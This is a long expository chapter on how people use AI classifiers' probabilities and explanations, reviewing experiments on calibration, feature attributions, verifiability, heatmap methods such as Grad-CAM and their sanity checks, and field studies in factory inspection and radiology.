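Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability of an opacity at 10%. She then sees that the classifier's probability is 30%. Across all patients, the two main findings were present in 14.7% of cases, so 30% is higher than usual and seems to be evidence for an opacity. Taken by itself, and assuming that the classifier is calibrated, its strength is

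(0.30 / 0.70) / (0.147 / 0.853) = 2.49.

If the classifier's figure were independent of her own reading, she should raise her odds from 0.11 to 0.11 × 2.49 = 0.28, a probability of 22%.

But her estimate and the classifier's are not independent, because both are based on the same image. The classifier's 30% may come from a faint shadow that she has also seen, judged harmless and already taken into account in her 10%. To find the correct probability, she would need to know how often patients have an opacity when she puts them at 10% and the classifier puts them at 30%. The second to fourth columns of the table give made-up results for 200 patients whom she would put at 10%.

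| Classifier's probability | Patients | With an opacity | Correct probability | If she treats the two as independent | With the weights fitted to real radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 4 | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| 30% | 50 | 4 | 8% | 22% | 15% |
| 70% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 60% | 22% |

In this example, she should respond to the classifier's 30% by lowering her estimate slightly, from 10% to 8%. The classifier gives a high probability to many of the patients in this group who have an opacity, so 30% is weak evidence against one. If she treated the 30% as independent, she would raise her estimate instead.

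The last column uses the researchers' estimated weights, *b* = 0.26 for the classifier and *d* = 0.88 for the radiologist's own view. For the 30% case, the odds are 2.49^0.26 × 0.11^0.88 = 0.18, or a probability of about 15%. The weights reflect two errors by the radiologists, who gave the classifier's evidence much too little weight and treated it as independent of what they had already seen.

Giving the classifier too little weight would not by itself have made them worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person who gives full weight to their own view and too little to the classifier still benefits, because they move in the right direction, though not far enough. The harm comes from treating overlapping evidence as independent. In the example, underweighting the classifier reduces that harm, since 15% is closer to the right answer than 22%.

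The real data show the same pattern. In 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments, the correct update and the one that assumes independence pointed in opposite directions. Seeing the classifier's probability increased the average error in these cases by 0.042. In another 25.1%, the two updates pointed in the same direction and assuming independence did not exaggerate the evidence. Seeing the probability reduced the average error in these cases by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, assuming independence exaggerated the evidence, and seeing the probability increased the average error by 0.032.

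These explanations are less certain than the average effect. The researchers had registered their main comparisons in advance, but not this analysis, which depends on a statistical estimate of what the correct answer would have been. The weights also describe a typical radiologist, and 48% of the participants improved with the classifier. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) supports part of the account with an experiment in which participants got a recommendation in words instead of a probability. They too gave it too little weight compared with their own first assessment, which suggests that a numerical format is not the only reason people discount a model's advice.

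### Loans and job applications

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, call the model's confidence the strongest predictor of people's accuracy. They reanalysed two earlier experiments, in which 146 people decided on loan applications and 96 on job applications. Every participant saw the model's prediction, a confidence figure and an explanation. One group saw how much each feature had contributed, and the other saw rules or a summary of the model's behaviour.

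When the model was right, participants' odds of deciding correctly were 2.8 times as great if its confidence was high. For those who saw rules or summaries, that corresponds to an increase in accuracy from about 49% to 73%. Feature attributions multiplied the odds by only about 1.5.

But this analysis covers only correct predictions. With two possible decisions, participants are right in these cases only if they follow the model, so the result shows that people follow it more when its confidence is high. They would probably follow it just as readily when it is confident and wrong. Applications with high confidence may also have been easier for people to judge on their own. Because everyone saw a confidence figure, the comparison can't show whether displaying one helps.

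Cau and Spano also examined 133 decisions in which the model was wrong and its confidence was low. Attributions seemed to reduce over-reliance among people who don't particularly enjoy effortful thinking and to increase it among those who do. This finding is based on few decisions and has a p-value of 0.041, so it needs a larger study before anyone designs a system around it.

### Scores that are too high or too low

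Had the scores in the income experiment been too high, participants would presumably have followed more of the model's mistakes.

Yet Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported in 2022 that people can make more accurate decisions when a model's stated probabilities are deliberately more extreme. The radiology results suggest that exaggeration can help because it offsets users' tendency to give a model's evidence too little weight. Suppose the classifier in the table above showed 2%, 52% and 97% instead of 5%, 30% and 70%, which doubles its evidence on the logarithmic scale. With the same weights, the radiologist would arrive at 7%, 19% and 36%. She would be closer to the correct probability in the first and last cases, but even further from it in the middle one, where the correct answer is 8%, because exaggeration increases the error from neglecting overlapping evidence. Exaggeration could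 also backfire if users learned to discount the scores or later used them for a decision that required the true probability.

A model's confidence can also affect users' confidence in their own judgement. In 2025 Jingshu Li and colleagues found that people's self-confidence moved towards the model's average confidence and stayed there. Most participants were already overconfident, and their calibration got worse.

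Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues used the same tendency to improve people's judgement in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026). In their experiment, 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell whose presence in large numbers indicates cancer. Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw a classifier's output after each judgement. Finally, they judged 180 cells without the classifier or any feedback.

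The classifier was right about 94% of the time, and participants knew this. The researchers randomly assigned 100 people to each of three versions of its output:

- The original probabilities were too cautious for such an accurate classifier, because it had learned from people's probability judgements.
- The recalibrated probabilities matched its accuracy, so more than 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%.
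- The label-only version showed "blast" or "non-blast" without a probability.

At the start, participants in all three groups were far too certain. In the group that would see the classifier's original probabilities, the average calibration curve showed that cells given a 95% probability of being blasts were actually blasts about 73% of the time. By the final test, this had risen to about 83%. Calibration error, measured as the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in this group and hardly changed in the other two. Seeing the original probabilities therefore improved people's calibration, even though those probabilities matched the classifier's own accuracy poorly, while seeing the well-calibrated ones did not.

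All three groups became more accurate at telling the cells apart, by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, with no clear difference between the groups. People who saw the cautious probabilities had learned to be less certain in general, but Hegeman and colleagues found no sign that they had learned which cells they should be less sure about. Like temperature scaling, this general drop in certainty improves calibration but doesn't help anyone identify the judgements that are likely to be wrong.

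The cautious probabilities helped because they were close to the confidence that the novices' own accuracy justified. An expert who is already cautious might learn the wrong lesson from them. The final test took place in the same session and without the classifier, so the experiment can't show how long the improvement lasts or whether cautious scores help people decide when to follow a prediction. The researchers suggest keeping the model's true probability available and clearly labelling any altered version as a teaching aid.

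## Explanations for review ratings and law school test questions

Only nine people saw Shapley values in the income experiment, too few to settle whether explanations help users. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019) reports an earlier, larger experiment on the fake hotel reviews already mentioned. People who saw an explanation with the model's prediction were right 8 to 11 percentage points more often than people who saw the prediction alone. But following this accurate model more often would also have improved their accuracy, as the earlier calculation showed.

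### Fake hotel reviews

The reviews covered 20 hotels in Chicago. Half came from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers invented the other half. The classifier was a linear model with a fixed weight for each word. A different group of 80 people received each kind of help, and each person judged 20 reviews.

| What participants saw with the review | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
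| Prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Prediction and shaded words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (Model alone) | 87.0% |

The shading marked the ten words with the largest weights, in darker blue for larger weights, but didn't show which class a word favoured. Another group saw ten words shaded at random. In a reanalysis of the data, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, estimate that the real shading raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over the prediction alone and the random shading by 7. Because random words can't show whether a review is fake, much of the benefit probably came from making people more willing to follow an accurate model.

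The published figures also allow an estimate of how many of the model's errors people caught. With the real shading, participants followed the model 78.7% of the time and were right 72.5% of the time. By the earlier equation, accuracy is *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*), where *r* and *w* are the shares of right and wrong predictions that people follow. The overall share followed is *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*. Subtracting accuracy from the share followed gives 0.062 = 0.13 × (2*w* − 1), so participants followed about 74% of the model's wrong predictions and 79% of its right ones. Lai and Tan found no significant difference between the two shares in this group.

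Participants followed the model more when the researchers falsely told them it was right about 50% of the time than when they saw no accuracy figure. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that this meant 5 times out of 10.

### A model no better than its users

To test whether explanations do more than persuade, researchers need a model that wouldn't make people more accurate if they always followed it. Bansal and colleagues published such an experiment, with 1,626 crowd workers, in 2021. They measured how accurate people were on their own and then picked test cases on which the model was about equally accurate.

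In two of the three tasks, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. The model was right on 42 of the 50, or 84%. In the third task, participants answered 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. Each question describes an argument and offers four answers, one of them correct. The model was right on 65% of the questions, and people in a pilot study were right on 67%.

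Some participants worked alone. All the others saw the model's prediction and its score, which the researchers had calibrated with isotonic regression for the reviews. One group saw nothing else, and the rest also saw one of these explanations:

- One-sided explanations gave the case for the predicted class. For reviews, LIME picked out the words that most favoured it.
- Two-sided explanations also gave the case for the second most likely class, in another colour.
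- Adaptive explanations were two-sided when the score was low and one-sided when it was high.

For the reviews, another group saw adaptive explanations with phrases a researcher had chosen by hand, to test whether better explanations would help more. For the law questions, no automatic method produced reasonable explanations, so a researcher wrote arguments of at most two sentences, including plausible ones for wrong answers.

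Participants received 5 cents for each review they judged correctly and a bonus if they got more than 90% right. Always following the model would not have earned them the bonus. They learned after each case whether they had been right.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the model was right 84% of the time. People who saw the model's prediction and score were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw one-sided explanations were right 88% of the time. Both groups did better than either unaided people or the model, as did every assisted group on all three tasks. But no explanation significantly improved accuracy over the prediction and score alone, and the hand-picked phrases did no better than LIME's.

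Each group had about 100 people, which was enough to make this result informative. Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimate that one-sided explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and 0 percentage points on beer reviews and between 0 and +2 on book reviews. Two-sided explanations lowered accuracy on beer reviews by 1 to 3 points. The experiment can't show how much the score contributed, because nobody saw a prediction without a score.

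Participants still liked some of the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive explanations with hand-picked phrases called the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the score. An earlier study, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), also found no clear gain from explanations over predictions alone among 300 people who predicted incomes and reoffending.

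### What an unchanged average can hide

On beer reviews and law questions, one-sided explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right. People were therefore more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but these opposite effects are not visible in the overall figures.

When 42 predictions are right and 8 are wrong, a small gain on the right ones can hide a large loss on the wrong ones. Suppose an explanation leads people to follow 2 more of every 100 right predictions. In 50 reviews, this adds 0.84 correct decisions. If people also follow about 10 more of every 100 wrong predictions, they lose the same amount, since 8 × 0.105 = 0.84. Average accuracy would not change, although users would catch noticeably fewer errors. A hospital that keeps a doctor in the process mainly to catch errors would have weakened this safeguard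 without seeing any change in average accuracy.

On book reviews, by contrast, people who saw one-sided explanations did about 5% better when the model was wrong than people who saw only the score. Bansal and colleagues suspect this was because most of the model's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to distrust it. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in the book task said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% for beer and 11% for the law questions. The model could also help less, because few book reviews were both hard for people and classified correctly by the model. It raised accuracy by only 2.2% relative to people working alone, compared with 20.1% on the law questions.

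This account is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the tasks differed in other ways. If it is correct, the effect of an explanation on over-reliance depends partly on which mistakes the model makes and whether users find out about them. Participants learned of the model's mistakes within seconds, but a cardiologist may wait weeks to learn that a warning was false.

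### Showing the case for the other class

The adaptive design grew out of a pilot study in which two-sided explanations seemed to reduce over-reliance, while one-sided ones worked better when the model was right. Bansal and colleagues tried to get both benefits by choosing the type of explanation based on the score. When the score for a beer review was below the median of 89.2%, the screen marked the strongest words for "positive" and for "negative". When the score was higher, it marked only the words for the predicted class.

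The score was a good basis for this, since the model was wrong on 7 of the 25 reviews below the median score and on only one of the 25 above it. The design also changed behaviour as intended, since participants agreed with low-score predictions less often than people who saw one-sided explanations did.

Yet final accuracy didn't rise significantly. As in the income experiment, the model was still right more often than wrong when its score was low. To benefit, participants had to recognise the seven wrong predictions among these, and it is unclear whether seeing explanations for both answers helped them do so. One prediction with a score above the median was also wrong, and participants saw an explanation only for the wrong answer.

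The score alone may also have given people most of the benefit that the adaptive design could offer. Suppose someone follows the model on the 25 high-score reviews and judges the others without help, with the usual accuracy of 82%. They would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 of the 50 right, or 89%, which is what the group with only the score achieved. This assumes that reviews that are hard for the model are no harder than usual for people. Of the 90 participants who mentioned using the score in their comments, 24 described a similar rule, saying they trusted the model only above some threshold, usually between 80% and 100%.

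### Making an answer cheaper to check

Checking predictions for errors takes effort, while accepting them takes almost none. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit, perhaps unconsciously. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

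This could explain the results on reviews and law questions. A beer review takes only seconds to read, so highlighted words save little work. A law question is hard, but assessing a written argument for one answer can be as hard as answering the question.

The researchers tested the idea with mazes in five studies involving a total of 731 people. Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right exactly 80% of the time, close to people's own accuracy of 83.5% in pilot tests. Its explanation was a coloured line along the route to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

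In the first study, 340 people saw either the suggestion alone or the suggestion with the line. On mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the line made no difference to over-reliance. On 50 by 50 mazes, which are tedious to solve, it clearly reduced over-reliance, and people chose the right exit more often. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on 25 by 25 mazes, but the effect was too uncertain to confirm.

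Other studies changed how much effort it took to use the explanation. People over-relied more when the route appeared as a list of words ("left, up, right") than when it appeared as the coloured line, and about as much as with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, as expected if people weigh effort against benefit.

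In the last study, participants chose between solving mazes with only the suggestion, for 100 credits, and solving them with the explanation, for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower reward until people had no clear preference, and used the credits they gave up to measure how much they valued the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for the coloured line than for the list of words.

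These experiments show convincingly that over-reliance is not inevitable, but they are less informative about the explanations that doctors see. The line fully justifies the answer, and a user can refute it by finding one place where it crosses a wall. A SHAP chart contains nothing a user could refute in this way. Vasconcelos and colleagues also designed every wrong explanation so that users could see the mistake in it, which real methods don't do.

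The account is also easy to fit to results after the fact. If an explanation doesn't reduce over-reliance on an easy task, one can conclude that it could save little effort, and if it doesn't on a hard task, that it was too hard to use. The researchers suggested that the result for medium mazes arose because these weren't hard enough. A stricter test would measure in advance how long people take to solve a case and to check it with the explanation, and use the difference to predict over-reliance.

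### Explanations that settle the question

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the stronger claim that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare this to computer science problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take an extremely long time, but anyone can check one by looking at each connection once.

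How much an explanation proves depends on both its format and the question. If a model answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives Ulm as the birthplace is enough to confirm the answer. But if a model calls a film review positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may end negatively. In a maze, a line to one exit proves that this exit can be reached, but to check which of three exits is nearest, the user needs to see the shortest route to each.

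A simple formula shows how much perfect checking could achieve. If users accept every right prediction, reject every wrong one, and solve the rejected cases with their usual accuracy *h*, then

team accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*.

On the law questions, where the model is right 65% of the time and people are right 67% of the time, this would be 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.67 = 0.88. Under the same assumptions, even a very weak model can help. In Fok and Weld's example, a model that is right 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time together reach 82%.

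Feature attributions usually let users make only the weaker check of whether the model's reason looks odd, and Fok and Weld identify two ways this check fails. The model may be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review, so nothing looks odd. Or it may be right for a bad reason, so the user rejects a correct answer. Even a user who avoids both mistakes has to solve the case from scratch after becoming suspicious, so the explanation saves no time.

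Fok and Weld support their claim by classifying 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification and the team did not beat both the person alone and the model alone. In three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, the team beat both although the explanation did not allow verification, but teams shown only predictions and scores also beat both. In the remaining five, the explanation allowed verification and the team beat both. The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification. Someone who didn't know the results might have sorted the borderline cases differently.

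Some predictions also can't be verified when they are made. Two loan applicants may have identical records and get the same prediction, yet one repays and the other doesn't. No explanation based on those records could help a bank tell which prediction is right. For this reason, Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each decision by its outcome. They would call reliance appropriate when the user follows their own judgment or the model's, whichever is more likely to be right given what is known. By that standard, a cardiologist who follows a well-founded warning has acted correctly even if the patient stays well.

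Later experiments have provided little clear support for the account. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 people judged a model's answers to questions about short texts, with various kinds of highlighting or written explanations. The answer was always in the text, so a good highlight should have made it easy to check. But people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and those who trusted the model more did worse. The model was wrong half the time, so distrusting it helped more than it would with an ordinary model. Supporters of the account could also argue that short texts are quick to search even without highlights.

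Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested feature attributions, examples and both together with 274 people. None improved reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations that contained examples seemed to make the model easier to understand, but people also relied more on wrong advice when they saw them.

### What an ideal user could learn

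Guo, Ustun and Hullman approach the question mathematically. They imagine an ideal user who knows how often each outcome occurs with each possible input and always makes the best choice. The value of some information *V* to this user is the average result of those best choices:

*R*(*V*) = average over *v* of [ max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* = *v* ) ].

Here *v* is what the user sees in one case, *a* is the decision, *s* is the truth, and *u* is the benefit of making that decision when *s* is true. If *x* is the input, *ŷ* the prediction and *z* the explanation, they prove that

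*R*(*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *R*(*x*, *ŷ*).

An explanation neither helps nor hurts an ideal user who has the input and the prediction. A method such as SHAP computes the explanation *z* from these two using a fixed model, so the user could work out *z* unaided. Any strategy that uses the explanation is therefore already available without it.

Suppose that half of 100 hotel reviews are fake. Of the 60 that use "my" often, 45 are fake, as are 5 of the other 40. Someone who knows these figures calls the first group fake and the second genuine, and is right 45 + 35 = 80 times. Shading the word "my" can't improve that score. Someone who has never noticed the pattern might be right 50 times, and the shading could help them get closer to 80. One of Lai and Tan's participants reported learning this cue from a practice review.

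The theorem therefore shows that an explanation can help only by getting people to use information they already have. An explanation can't supply missing information, such as the result of a blood test that nobody ordered. This doesn't make explanations useless, because by the same reasoning a prediction adds nothing for an ideal user who has all of the model's input, and real people clearly benefit from predictions.

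Before they test any explanation, researchers can therefore estimate how accurate an ideal user could be with the input, and compare this with how much information people's decisions already contain. In the hotel study, decisions made without explanations captured only about a fifth of the possible gain over guessing, so there was plenty of room for explanations to help. In the sentiment tasks, most of the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's decisions didn't already reflect. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say that this comparison would have predicted the disappointing results, although they made the calculation several years after the experiment.

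Guo, Ustun and Hullman also disagree with Fok and Weld. They think an explanation can be useful without proving the answer, as long as it leads people to make better use of what they know. For example, a statement of the model's overall accuracy doesn't verify any single prediction, but it could prompt a doctor to rely more on her own examination. They disagree partly because Fok and Weld ask whether a person and a model together do better than either alone, while Guo, Ustun and Hullman ask whether decisions improve at all. The hotel explanations improved people's decisions, but not enough for the person and model together to outperform both the person alone and the model alone.

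Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, applied the theory by adapting SHAP to design explanations around what people miss. Their version uses people's past decisions to estimate how much a prediction could add to human judgement, then divides that value, rather than the prediction itself, among the features. In an online experiment, people who saw a chart of these values with an ordinary SHAP chart reduced their errors more than people who saw only the ordinary chart or no explanation. The method needs records of people's decisions and the correct answers, which a hospital with a new classifier might not have.

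### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis can detect effects that are too small for a single experiment to find. Schemmer and colleagues did the first one on this question in 2022. They searched hundreds of papers but found only nine suitable studies, as Pafla and colleagues report. Together, these studies showed no significant effect of explanations on accuracy compared with AI advice alone.

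*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. As mentioned earlier, teams of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Teams did better than either alone where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. About half of the 370 comparisons involved an explanation, according to Guo, Ustun and Hullman, and explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

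The same team's 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over working alone (p = 0.002). However, people also gained more where the AI was better than they were, and the researchers tested each factor separately. If experiments with explanations tended to use more accurate AI, that accuracy could have caused the gain linked to explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded simple classifiers, so a study like Lai and Tan's would not have qualified.

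The results behind the averages vary widely. In the 2026 analysis, about 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The average shortfall against the better of person and AI was 0.35 standard deviations across 54 experiments, but 0.20 without eight unusual ones. Neither figure is a sound basis for predicting what will happen in a particular clinic.

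The hotel and beer reviews show the problem on a small scale. Highlighted words raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points in the hotel experiment and lowered it by about 1 point in the beer experiment. The average, a gain of 4.5 points, is far from both results. Because these analyses pool overall performance, the beer result would count as a slight loss, and the pooled figure wouldn't show that people had accepted more of both the model's right answers and its wrong ones.

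## Heatmaps for factory inspection and dog breeds

Results vary as much for heatmaps as for highlighted words. At a Siemens factory, heatmaps helped workers follow more of a model's correct predictions and overrule more of its wrong ones. But one kind of heatmap made people worse at judging whether a classifier had named the right breed of dog in a photograph. Whether a heatmap helps seems to depend on what it marks and whether the user can recognise what is there.

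### How to compute a heatmap

LIME finds the important parts of a picture by greying out patches. A faster approach uses the network's own calculations. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated how quickly the logit for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly. This rate of change is the *gradient*. A colour photograph stores three values for each pixel, so each pixel has three gradients, and the heatmap shows the largest of them, ignoring plus and minus signs:

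importance of a pixel = max over red, green and blue of |∂*z* / ∂*x*|.

Here *z* is the logit and *x* is the pixel's value in one colour. If the three gradients are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the pixel's importance is 0.5. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all pixels. A small change to a bright pixel would alter the logit a lot, but the map doesn't show whether the pixel counts for or against the class.

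Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with larger regions instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces many *feature maps*, small grids that show how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages these gradients to get one weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

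*αₖ* = average over cells of ∂*z* / ∂*Aₖ*, and heatmap = max(0, Σ *αₖ* · *Aₖ*).

*Aₖ* is feature map *k* and *αₖ* is its weight. Suppose a picture shows a cat at the top and a dog at the bottom, and the network has only two feature maps with four cells each. Map 1 responds to stripes and map 2 responds to muzzles. Their weights for the class "cat" are 2 and −1.

| Part of the picture | Map 1 | Map 2 | 2 × map 1 − map 2 | Heatmap for "cat" |
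|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Top right | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bottom left | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The heatmap marks the top left. It doesn't show that stripes were the reason, because the method adds the feature maps together and keeps only the totals.

In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had only 14 by 14 cells, and the method stretches this grid to the size of the picture. They acknowledged that such a coarse map can show where a cat is without making clear why the network called it a "tiger cat". To add detail, they multiplied the map by the output of guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted the cat's stripes, ears and eyes.

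### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

A crisp heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputing the heatmaps at each stage. In a second test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels. It memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests.

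Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. So the stripes in the tiger cat's heatmap are weak evidence that the network used stripes, because guided backpropagation might have outlined them anyway, much as an edge-finding filter would.

Integrated Gradients had a less obvious problem. Its heatmap still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, no longer matched the originals at all. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the heatmap for a sound explanation.

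*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on guided backpropagation but accepts the basic idea of the checks. It describes tests on pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. In these tests, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its heatmaps clearly differed from those of a random network. Whether a method passes the checks can therefore depend on the test pictures.

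Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new kind of heatmap, which changed considerably when the model's weights were random. Passing the check shows only that a heatmap depends on the model, and a user also needs to be able to do something with it.

### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

The strongest evidence that heatmaps can help users catch errors comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment run in the summer of 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Workers had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from photographs, and 28 of the boards were defective. A model gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model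 could be wrong, but they did not know how accurate it was.

Of the 56 workers who took part, the researchers excluded six who ran out of time and two who approved every board. The remaining 48 averaged almost 14 years of work experience. The researchers had randomly assigned 22 of them to see only the quality figure and 26 to see the figure with a heatmap.

In early 2024, Senoner and colleagues repeated the design with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. The table gives the results of both experiments. For the factory workers, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards they rejected and the share of faultless boards they approved, which keeps the many faultless boards from dominating the result.

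| | Boards, figure only | Boards, with heatmap | X-rays, figure only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 26 | 61 | 52 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised the factory workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). The model alone reached 95.6%, and 19 of the 26 workers with heatmaps were more accurate than that. Workers with and without heatmaps took about five seconds per board. No group worked without the model, so it is unclear how much the quality figure alone helped.

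The better rate of catching errors rests on very few boards. Senoner and colleagues report that the model was wrong about only five of the 200, flagging three faultless boards and missing two defective ones. On those five boards, workers with heatmaps let through 4 errors in 130 decisions, and those without let through 15 in 110. The difference is statistically significant, but five different errors might have been harder to spot. The average worker with heatmaps made about ten more correct decisions overall than one without, and nine or ten of these came from overruling the model less often when it was right.

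### What the inspectors could check

The factory model had learned only from pictures of faultless boards, and its quality score measured how closely a new board resembled them. The heatmap, which was not a Grad-CAM map, coloured the areas where the board differed from faultless ones, so it broke the score down by location. Workers in both groups also had a reference photograph of a faultless board on the screen.

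A worker could therefore compare the marked spot with the same spot on the reference photograph and see whether a part was missing, wrong or the wrong way round. If the parts matched, the model had probably reacted to something harmless. The comparison took seconds and little expertise, and the heatmap, like the coloured line through a maze, saved the worker from searching the whole picture. When the researchers repeated the task with people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the factory workers.

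A plain box around the suspicious area might have helped just as much. The experiment didn't include one, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from explaining the model and how much from pointing at a likely defect. This may not matter to a factory manager, but it affects how far the result applies to classifiers whose heatmaps don't point at defects.

The radiologists saw Grad-CAM maps, which marked the regions that had most influenced the classifier's output. Their balanced accuracy rose by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3) because they raised fewer false alarms; they found no more lesions than the group without heatmaps. The published figures imply that the average radiologist cleared about four more of the 43 X-rays without lesions.

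Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefit of heatmaps to people following right predictions more often and overruling wrong ones more often. With heatmaps, the radiologists did follow right predictions more often, but they overruled 132 of 260 wrong predictions (51%), compared with 176 of 305 (58%) without heatmaps. This drop could be due to chance, especially since the classifier was again wrong on only five images, but there is no sign that heatmaps helped radiologists catch errors. A shadow on an X-ray can be a lesion or something harmless, and the radiologists had no picture of the same chest without the shadow for comparison. Even when they knew which shadow had influenced the classifier, they still had to decide whether it was a lesion.

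### Everyday objects and dog breeds

In Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, 320 people without special training judged whether a classifier's label for a photograph was right. About half of them saw pictures from ImageNet, many of them of everyday objects. The rest saw only dogs, from 120 breeds. Everyone saw the label and its score, and before each question they read a short definition of the class and saw three typical pictures of it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five displays:

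- The score-only display had no explanation.
- Grad-CAM showed a coarse heatmap.
- Extremal Perturbation showed a heatmap of the small set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest score.
- The salient-object map highlighted whatever stood out in the picture, without using the classifier at all.
- Similar examples were the three training pictures of the predicted class that most resembled the new picture, as measured inside the network.

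The researchers also tried plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the heatmaps were too noisy. For each of the two collections, they chose 150 pictures with correct labels, 150 with incorrect labels, and 150 that they had subtly altered to make the classifier fail. The first two columns of results cover all these pictures, and the last two leave out the altered ones.

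| Display | ImageNet, correct judgements | Dogs, correct judgements | Dogs, right labels accepted | Dogs, wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 72.4% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Similar examples | 76.1% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

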